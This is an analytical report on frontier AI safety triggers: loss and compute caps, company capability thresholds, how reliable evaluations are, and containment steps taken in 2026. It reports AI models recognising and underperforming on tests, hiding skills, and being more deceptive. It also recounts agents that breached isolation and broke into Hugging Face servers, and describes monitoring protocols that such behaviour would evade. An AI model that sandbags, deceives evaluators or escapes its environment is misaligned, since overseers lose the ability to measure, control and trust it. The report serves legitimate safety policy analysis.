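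Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including shortcuts the designers did not intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Faisal, Kaplan expects that a cap could lead companies to pretrain smaller models and then train them harder. Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage.

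Larsen and colleagues say the first objection shows that the proposal is incomplete, not that it should be rejected, because companies could add limits on later training. That seems right, though they also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Their answer works less well against the third objection. If a cap moves effort from a safer method to a riskier one, the incomplete rule could do harm before anyone completes it. How much harm depends on whether reinforcement learning is the riskier method, and Kaplan has data on this but has published little of it.

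Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which they call overhang. A company under a cap would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Thieves could steal those methods, or the company could abandon the agreement and quickly return close to the old trend. They would therefore like companies to limit pretraining research as well as pretraining itself. They still support the cap as it stands because they think almost every way of slowing down builds up some kind of overhang and the time gained is worth having.

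Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a score for a model's overall ability after all its training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and verify the figures for models that the public can't use. He links these measures to Amodei's proposal that a company wait a set period after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build the next one.

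### How much progress a cap would miss

Kaplan's pairs of models show that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but seven hand-picked models can't show how fast this usually happens. Ivanov tried to measure the rate on models whose weights anyone can download, and published the result as *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* on 30 November 2026, eight days after Pachocki's essay.

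He took every open-weight reasoning model for which he could find both an Epoch Capabilities Index score and the pretrained model underneath, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. This gave him 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He ran the pretrained models on text published after all of them had finished collecting data, so none could have memorised it. Then he fitted a straight-line formula:

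capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

In the formula, b is how much capability changes with the pretrained model's loss, and c is how much capability rises each year when the loss stays the same. A cap on loss would not limit the progress measured by c. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90).

Ivanov's estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. Models with the same loss therefore improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (6.9 / 13.3), with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

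If the same share applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. An advance that would otherwise take a year would take about 23 months, or 16 to 34 months across the interval. Ivanov does not think this makes the cap a bad idea, and suggests that half speed may even be about right. But a company that called the cap a pause would be misdescribing it, because progress would slow rather than stop.

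The study also addresses an objection Ord raised to OpenAI's curve. OpenAI tests its models on code, and newer models train on more code, so their scores might improve for that reason alone. Ivanov used web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice hardly affected the result. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one company, could move the estimate further, but 52% was within the margin of error of every such variant.

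Ivanov acknowledges that it is much less certain whether the 52% would hold for closed models. In his data, developers were free to improve pretraining and later training together. Under a cap, they would move money and staff into whatever remained legal, and the 6.9 points could become 9 or 10. The figure could also fall, because later training may run into diminishing returns when the underlying model stops improving. Developers of open-weight models can also follow methods that leading companies have already shown to work, which is easier than inventing them.

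The sample is also limited because all 19 models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning. OpenAI made that change between GPT-4o and o3, which came out less than a year apart. On Kaplan's figures, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. That is roughly three times Ivanov's yearly rate, although Kaplan and Ivanov used different versions of the index. Another invention on that scale would not trigger a cap on loss.

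### Limits on training compute

Training compute is an older candidate for the trigger, and it is much easier to measure than loss. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ FLOP. A company can calculate this before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, though detecting hidden computation is a separate problem. A compute limit can also cover reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss can't.

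The problem is that the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how quickly this happens by combining model designs and training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute a 2019 developer needed for the same result, so efficiency nearly doubled each year on average.

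A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to fall to about 5 × 10²⁵ after one year, and to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ after six, to keep restricting the same level of ability. These numbers are rough because the experiments used one ten-millionth of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and efficiency may improve at a different rate on larger runs.

Anthropic's models suggest that the problem occurs at full scale. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. Faisal notes that outsiders had assumed much higher figures. A company could have promised in good faith to pause at 10²⁶ and then released some of the most capable models in the world without reaching that trigger. Kaplan still considers compute possibly the most important resource for AI research,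 which is a reason to keep counting it even if it makes a poor threshold.

A loss limit handles efficiency gains better than a compute limit does. If a new method lets a company reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the loss limit reflects the change but the compute limit does not. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

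### What a score needs before it can serve as a trigger

A company can sensibly tie a promise to a score only if the score tracks danger, means the same thing at every company, is hard for the company to manipulate, and can be checked by outsiders.

| | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks danger | In part; misses reinforcement learning | Better, but an average can hide one dangerous skill | Less well each year, as efficiency improves |
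| Comparable between companies | Only with shared text and a shared unit | Yes for a public index, no for a private one | Yes, if companies agree what to count |
| Hard to manipulate | No, unless auditors inspect the training | In part; a model can underperform in tests | Fairly, though better methods get around it |
| Checkable by outsiders | Needs access to the pretrained model | Needs access to unreleased models | Largely, from records of chips and hours |

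All three measures are worst at indicating danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for it today. A capability index comes closer, because Epoch AI can convert a score on its index into an expected result on each benchmark. But the index combines the benchmarks into one general scale, so a model that is average at chemistry and exceptional at breaking into computers could have an unremarkable score.

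Making losses comparable across companies is mostly an engineering problem. Two companies that split text differently will report different losses for the same quality of prediction. In the "cats chase mice" example, the three logarithms added up to 4.16, which gave a loss of 1.39 when divided by three tokens. A model that split the phrase into six tokens and assigned the whole phrase the same probability would have a loss of 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text. The third party would have to keep the text secret so that companies couldn't train on it. Someone would therefore have to bring the model to the text or the text to the model under supervision.

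Outsiders would have the most trouble checking the most important models. Anyone can test a released product, but the lowest point on Anthropic's curve is an internal system. Even for a released model, the loss is measured before reinforcement learning, and users normally get access only afterward. Scoring a finished model on an index requires less access to the training process, but by then the company already has the weights.

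The conditions suggest using several scores at once and starting the response when any one of them reaches its threshold. Loss would show a jump in pretraining before a model was finished, and a capability index would show the gains from later training. Using several scores would also cause more false alarms. GPT-4.5 would have set off a loss trigger at 0.90, causing a delay over a model that turned out to be less capable than o3. A company could make false alarms less disruptive by having the score trigger an outside inquiry first, and pausing only if the inquiry found a reason to.

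Someone would still have to choose the numbers. Larsen and colleagues analyse a version of the proposal in which developers would not train models with a lower perplexity than the current leader's for at least the next few months. This version doesn't require predicting which abilities would appear at 0.70. However, it would let companies that are behind catch up while the leader stood still. Enforcing it would also require knowing which company is the leader, and the published curves can't show that.

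## Using dangerous capabilities or faster AI research as the trigger

Safety frameworks base their triggers on specific dangers rather than a score. A company identifies a threat, such as a biological weapon, works out what level of model capability would bring it closer, and promises to act when a model reaches that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls these levels capability thresholds. A company that uses them doesn't have to decide whether a model is AGI, and even a model with no long-term memory can cross one. But the company does have to judge whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, without being able to test this by letting someone try.

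### Three frameworks side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists it as current (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, from April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is from April 2025. OpenAI tracks three areas and sets measurable thresholds at two levels in each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains what the two levels mean in general.

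| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High: could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Critical: could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to it | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Biological weapons | The same two levels | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale; a lower level covers "significant but not severe harm" |
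| Loss of control | No threshold; related abilities are research topics | Systems with wide access and some autonomy, for which sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier is "plausible" | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" the model undermining human control |
| Automated AI research | The same two levels, under "AI self-improvement" | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" through the use of AI; at a higher level, automating any team's work |

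Only Google DeepMind has an entry in every row. Anthropic leaves out cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice. The omission is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's September essay, which gave a swarm of agents attacking computers as one of two reasons for slowing down. Anthropic could answer that its loss-of-control threshold covers such a swarm, but that threshold would not cover cyberattacks by a criminal whose model does what he asks.

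OpenAI has the opposite gap. It treats long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research topics, so a model that was very good at evading its overseers would reach a threshold only if it also qualified under cybersecurity or self-improvement.

All three companies rely on words of degree such as "severe", "significant" and "substantially". Anthropic defines some of them in footnotes. For new biological and chemical weapons, it describes harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, a team with millions of dollars, and a pool of perhaps a few hundred experts whom the model would replace. Anthropic compares the model's help with what people could do using the best AI of 2023, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, so a company that measured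 against the previous model might never find a significant difference. However, when Google DeepMind later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards.

The companies are more cautious about what they promise to do once a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI says it won't deploy such a model until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse if OpenAI releases the model, and probably safeguards against misalignment if it uses the model widely inside the company. In that version, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

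Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that reaches one of its critical levels. For AI research, it also requires one before high-risk internal use. Neither rule makes these safeguards a condition of further development. The company also recommends security levels for protecting model weights across the field, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher levels withstand stronger attackers. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for cyber and biological dangers, level 3 for accelerated research and level 4 for fully automated research, but it can accept less if it judges the existing security adequate.

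Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If AI research passes Anthropic's threshold, the company plans to pursue unusually ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble, systematically assess its models' alignment, and write reports that outsiders review. Security at about RAND level 4 appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. If it has a model over this threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises more firmly to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

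### From a danger to a verdict

To apply any of these thresholds, a company chooses a threat, builds tests for it, tries to bring out the model's full ability, sets a safety margin and makes a decision. Each step involves judgment, and at any of them a company can make a favorable result more likely without falsifying anything.

The right test depends largely on whom the company is worried about, because a model that adds nothing to a state weapons laboratory might greatly help two graduates working on their own. Convenience also matters. Anthropic's research threshold nominally covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company currently tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

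Good tests have become scarce. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set a bound. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic. Three months later, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1 but relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic has the same difficulty, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant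 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, giving it software tools, or taking the best of many attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy updates that some of its evaluations had lacked such basic techniques, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Google DeepMind points out that people who want to misuse a model may work much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than the company's testers did. It expects no outsider to try harder than Google to speed up AI research, so for the AI research threshold it may also use evidence of its own progress.

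The margin has to cover whatever a model, or its successor, might gain before the next test. Anthropic's first policy asked for a sixfold buffer, meaning roughly that a model trained with six times the effective compute should still fall short of the threshold. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more hardware. In 2024, the company dropped the number because it could not predict abilities well enough to justify a precise figure. A fixed buffer would also run out sooner as progress sped up. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with effective compute growing ninefold a year, and at that rate a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress doubled in pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the buffer would last about five months.

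Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds meant to warn it early when a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If a model crosses an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the company's response may include moving the threshold. This is sensible if the company set the threshold in the wrong place, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the company moved it for that reason or because it had become inconvenient.

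After an assessment, someone still has to decide how to handle any remaining doubt. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much as the threshold would have required. OpenAI took a similar approach to a later model when it concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities.

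A rule that applies whenever a company cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold makes the company bear the consequences of its own uncertainty, which gives it a reason to build better tests. The rule will also be triggered more often as tests saturate, whether or not the models have become dangerous. Waiting for proof that a model has crossed the threshold would reward a company for testing badly.

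### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose 20% of the models a company tests are over a threshold. Its test catches 90% of them and gives a false alarm on 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are over the threshold, and the test misses 20 of these. The other 800 are under it, and the test clears 720. That makes 740 clean results, 20 of them wrong, so a model with a clean result has a 2.7% chance of being over the threshold.

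Now suppose that weak elicitation cuts detection to 50%. The test misses 100 dangerous models and still clears the 720 safe ones, and the chance after a clean result rises to 100 in 820, or 12%. The company would see the same clean result in both cases. In general, if p is the share of models over the line, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

chance of being over after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

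The starting share matters as much as the quality of the test. With false alarms still at 10%, the formula gives:

| Share of models really over the line | After a clean result, 90% detection | After a clean result, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |

A test that finds no dangerous capability becomes less reassuring as models approach a threshold. Repeating the test may not help much. If the testers missed an ability because they didn't give the model the right tools, they will probably miss it again.

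Companies don't know how often their tests catch a model that has passed the threshold. To measure this directly, they would need models already known to have passed it, and none exist for a capability that no model has yet reached. Testers can partly estimate the rate by training a model to hide a skill and checking whether a second team can recover it. It is uncertain how well the results apply to a model that hides a skill without being trained to, or one that doesn't show a skill because testers haven't found the right prompt.

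Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. A model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary work might perform below its ability in a test of dangerous skills, or behave unusually well in a test of its conduct. Suppose half of the models over the line in the first example underperformed in this way. Detection would fall from 90% to 45%, and a clean result would leave a 13% chance that the model was dangerous. The 45% is also an average. The most capable models are probably the best at recognising tests, so the test would miss them most often, even though they are the ones it was meant to catch.

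In its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep showing that its models won't commit sabotage, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR had raised a related concern earlier in the year about the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. None of this establishes how often a model has passed a test by recognising it.

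Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be doing this. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading. These checks work only while a model's reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing, and only if the developer answers honestly.

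Google DeepMind's loss-of-control threshold is particularly vulnerable to a model that recognises when it is being tested. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company may still accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question. That judgment rests largely on observing the model's behaviour, which the model could change during tests.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

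A company can avoid some of these problems by measuring the speed of its own research. It has a strong commercial reason to get the most out of its models at work, so poor elicitation is less likely. A model could hide its contribution only by underperforming on real projects. Anthropic uses this approach in the most precise of the three companies' thresholds for AI research.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Further acceleration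 must also seem likely if the trend continues.

Progress must be at least twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research, and the other is the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a company would expect to gain 10 points a year on some capability index without AI's help, and its best earlier pace was 12. It would need to gain 24 points a year to meet the threshold. A gain of 22 would not be enough, even though it is more than double the expected pace. A gain of 24 would not count either if it came simply from buying many more chips.

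Anthropic has had to clarify the wording repeatedly. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. That could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the former. The two can differ a great deal, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Part of the reason, according to Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, is that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of a researcher's time and then became instantaneous, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, because the other work would take as long as before.

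In July, Anthropic addressed a harder case. If easy discoveries were running out, progress without AI might fall to 6 points a year while AI kept it at 12, so AI would account for half of all progress. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. It intends the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors faster and faster, and it acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

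The decision is consistent with that purpose, but a company could still gradually hand most of its research to AI systems, and lose much of its understanding of how they work, without ever doubling its pace of research. The first route, full replacement of the research staff, would apply only at the very end of this process. Anthropic suggests it might make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter duties attached.

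Google DeepMind's version is simpler and vaguer. Its first AI research level applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. The company gives no number for "substantially", and the wording covers only acceleration that has already happened.

### Meeting a threshold on a forecast

In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*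 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. With errors of that size, whether a company has met an observed threshold depends mostly on whether uncertain cases are decided for or against it.

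Anthropic changed its position that autumn. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the prospectus it filed before its planned sale of shares. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not on what current models had shown.

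In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be over the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it is clearly ahead applies once it has, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, which it defines by the same threshold. Because the filing doesn't name a model, a reader still can't tell whether that part of the condition is met.

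The argument for counting a forecast is that it gives a company more time to prepare. Anthropic says in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished. If the pace of progress doubles and the change takes nine months to stand out from the usual noise, the company will by then have made eighteen months' worth of progress at the old pace. It may only be starting on security measures that take a year to build. A trigger based on expected acceleration would let it start before the faster models exist.

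Forecasts are much harder for an outsider to check. METR could examine the data behind the August estimate and disagree with how Anthropic described it. Zinner points out that the November filing gives no date or size for the expected acceleration and does not identify the models that would cause it. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were also among the material it stopped METR from publishing. The word "expect" has no set probability, so one executive might use it at 90% and another at 51%. Without a date and a number, nobody can later show that the forecast was wrong.

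The "expect" clause also gives the company discretion over timing. If Anthropic believed in August that its factor of just under two was still rising, it could arguably have declared the threshold met then. It also had a reason to wait, because it was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came mostly from causes other than AI, which would fail the automation requirement. But it thought AI was a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. A company could therefore have used the same wording to defend either declaring the threshold met or waiting.

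The declaration is somewhat better evidence than an ordinary announcement, because companies that mislead investors in a prospectus risk being sued. But that risk mostly discourages companies from leaving risks out, and they face little penalty for warning of too many. Declaring the threshold met also committed Anthropic to little new work, since it had already planned most of what follows. If meeting the threshold had required Anthropic to stop training, its executives would have had a strong reason to judge that it had not been met.

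A company could keep most of the extra time and make its forecast easier to check. Each quarter, it could give an outside evaluator a dated prediction of its models' scores over the next year, with probabilities and an estimate of how much of the gain would come from automated research. The evaluator could hold back the sensitive figures until they were out of date, then publish them beside the results. A forecast above an agreed probability would start the preparations that take longest and do least harm if the forecast is wrong, such as better security and fuller logging. An observed doubling, or an outside finding that the company could no longer rule one out, would start the more burdensome measures. A company could still skew its predictions to avoid the trigger, but after a year or two of published misses in the same direction, the evaluator would have grounds to say it was doing this.

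## Containment: what the company must do once a trigger is met

Containment limits what a model can reach and who can use or copy it. The measures range from keeping a product off the market to switching the model off. OpenAI and Anthropic tried most of them between April and November 2026. They usually acted because something had gone wrong, not because a model had crossed a published threshold, and they worked out many of the details along the way.

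### From a delayed release to a shutdown

| Measure | What it costs | What risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold release | Sales, and ground lost to rivals; hardly any extra staff | Employees still use the model, and thieves can still steal it |
| Restrict internal use | Slower research and coding; a permissions system and someone to rule on exceptions | Approved users can misuse the model, and it can still act during training and tests |
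| Cut network access | Engineers to build offline copies of the tools and data the model needs | Flaws in the barrier, and staff who carry the model's output across it |
| Tighten protection of the weights | Security specialists, encryption, and slower work because fewer people have access | Attackers stronger than the defences, and anything the model does where it is supposed to run |
| Stop evaluations | Little money, but the company stops learning what the model can do | Training may continue while nobody measures the result |
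| Stop training | Idle or reassigned hardware, and a delay to later models | The weights that already exist, which staff can still run |
| Shut the model down | All use of it, including by paying customers and safety researchers | Copies elsewhere, and programs the model has left on other computers |

The order is only rough, because the measures cover different things. A company can hold back a model's release for a year while using it every day to write code internally. It can also stop training and keep selling the models it has already built.

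Containment also takes staff away from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

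OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it covers. If half of a company's computing needed such monitoring, the company would have to buy 10% more hardware or do about 9% less work. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

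The cost of a training pause is harder to estimate. If a company's training hardware costs $20 million a day whether or not anyone uses it, leaving it idle for two weeks would waste $280 million. But the company would use most of the hardware for other work, so the bigger loss is probably the delay to its next models.

If testing a model has caused damage, it would make more sense for the company to stop both testing and training, then restart testing first, than to stop testing alone. Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to see its full ability, which can make a test riskier than ordinary use. Stopping the tests is an easy way to remove that risk, but without them the company can't tell whether its model has met a trigger. If training continues in the meantime, the company is building a stronger model without measuring it.

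### Protecting the weights

The scale for weight security that RAND published in 2024 has five levels.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend levels on the RAND scale, but a recommendation doesn't show that a company has reached that level. In their August posts, OpenAI and Anthropic mention encryption, tighter network controls and fewer accounts with access to the weights, but don't give a RAND level. Anthropic has also used its own scale. In 2025 it applied the ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model required it.

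An outsider can't work out a company's security level from a list of its measures, because a thief needs only one route that the company overlooked. Companies have a fair reason to keep the details private, but attackers would learn very little from a level certified by an auditor.

A company acting alone may not be able to reach the top of the scale. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help.

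The scale also deals mainly with theft, while most of the trouble in 2026 came from what models did in the environments where their developers had put them. Anthropic now lists its own models breaking out of its systems as a risk alongside theft. Some defences work against both, such as Anthropic's setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which hinders a thief copying the weights and a model trying to reach the internet.

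Even a large security effort can miss a way for a model to get out. Anthropic admits that its spring security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during such evaluations. The models did not have to break through any barrier, because a partner had left internet access open by mistake.

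### OpenAI's pauses, from July to November 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes problems that began during cybersecurity tests of an internal research model with reduced safeguards. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never meant to release it. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in settings that allowed neither. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were. They fixed the problems they had found, and the tests resumed.

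Within days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An internal alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and it connected the two events the next day, nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

OpenAI then quarantined the model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. It also stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, though no capability rating had prompted any of these steps.

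The rating came next and concerned a different model, the upcoming Astra. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which roughly means it could attack well-defended systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation and stronger protection of the weights. The company also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

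On 18 August, it added that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also said that a significant number of jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were waiting for more secure environments.

OpenAI had promised part of this in advance. Fortune (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also says the framework required the slowdown. But the practical terms, which OpenAI settled in August, were a two-week pause for models intended for release, with an exemption for Astra work that already met the new security standard, so not all Astra training had to stop. OpenAI could fairly answer that it had failed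 to rule out the Critical level but had not confirmed it.

The written promise may have contributed little to the pause. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for acting, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". After such a public failure, it had strong reasons to slow down even without a framework. On the day it described the pause, OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

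The largest change was in monitoring. OpenAI had previously focused on the uses it considered riskiest and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, which must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

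That rule puts the burden of proof on continuing, which is unusual among the commitments described so far. Staff don't have to show that the model is dangerous before they stop it; being in doubt after half an hour is enough.

OpenAI resumed work one job at a time. It first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload and moved safety and alignment research into the new environments before other work. It ran smaller training jobs to gather evidence before attempting the largest one. The company did not publish what evidence would be enough to end the hold, so outsiders could not have predicted when it would end or judged whether it ended too early.

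A second pause followed within five weeks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The company's monitors caught this barrier failure, unlike the earlier one.

During that pause, on 28 September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for loss of control, so this decision seems to have rested on an internal standard that outsiders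 could not read beforehand. Shelving the model may well have hurt OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. A company with good unpublished standards may behave better than its published promises require, but outsiders cannot hold it to those standards.

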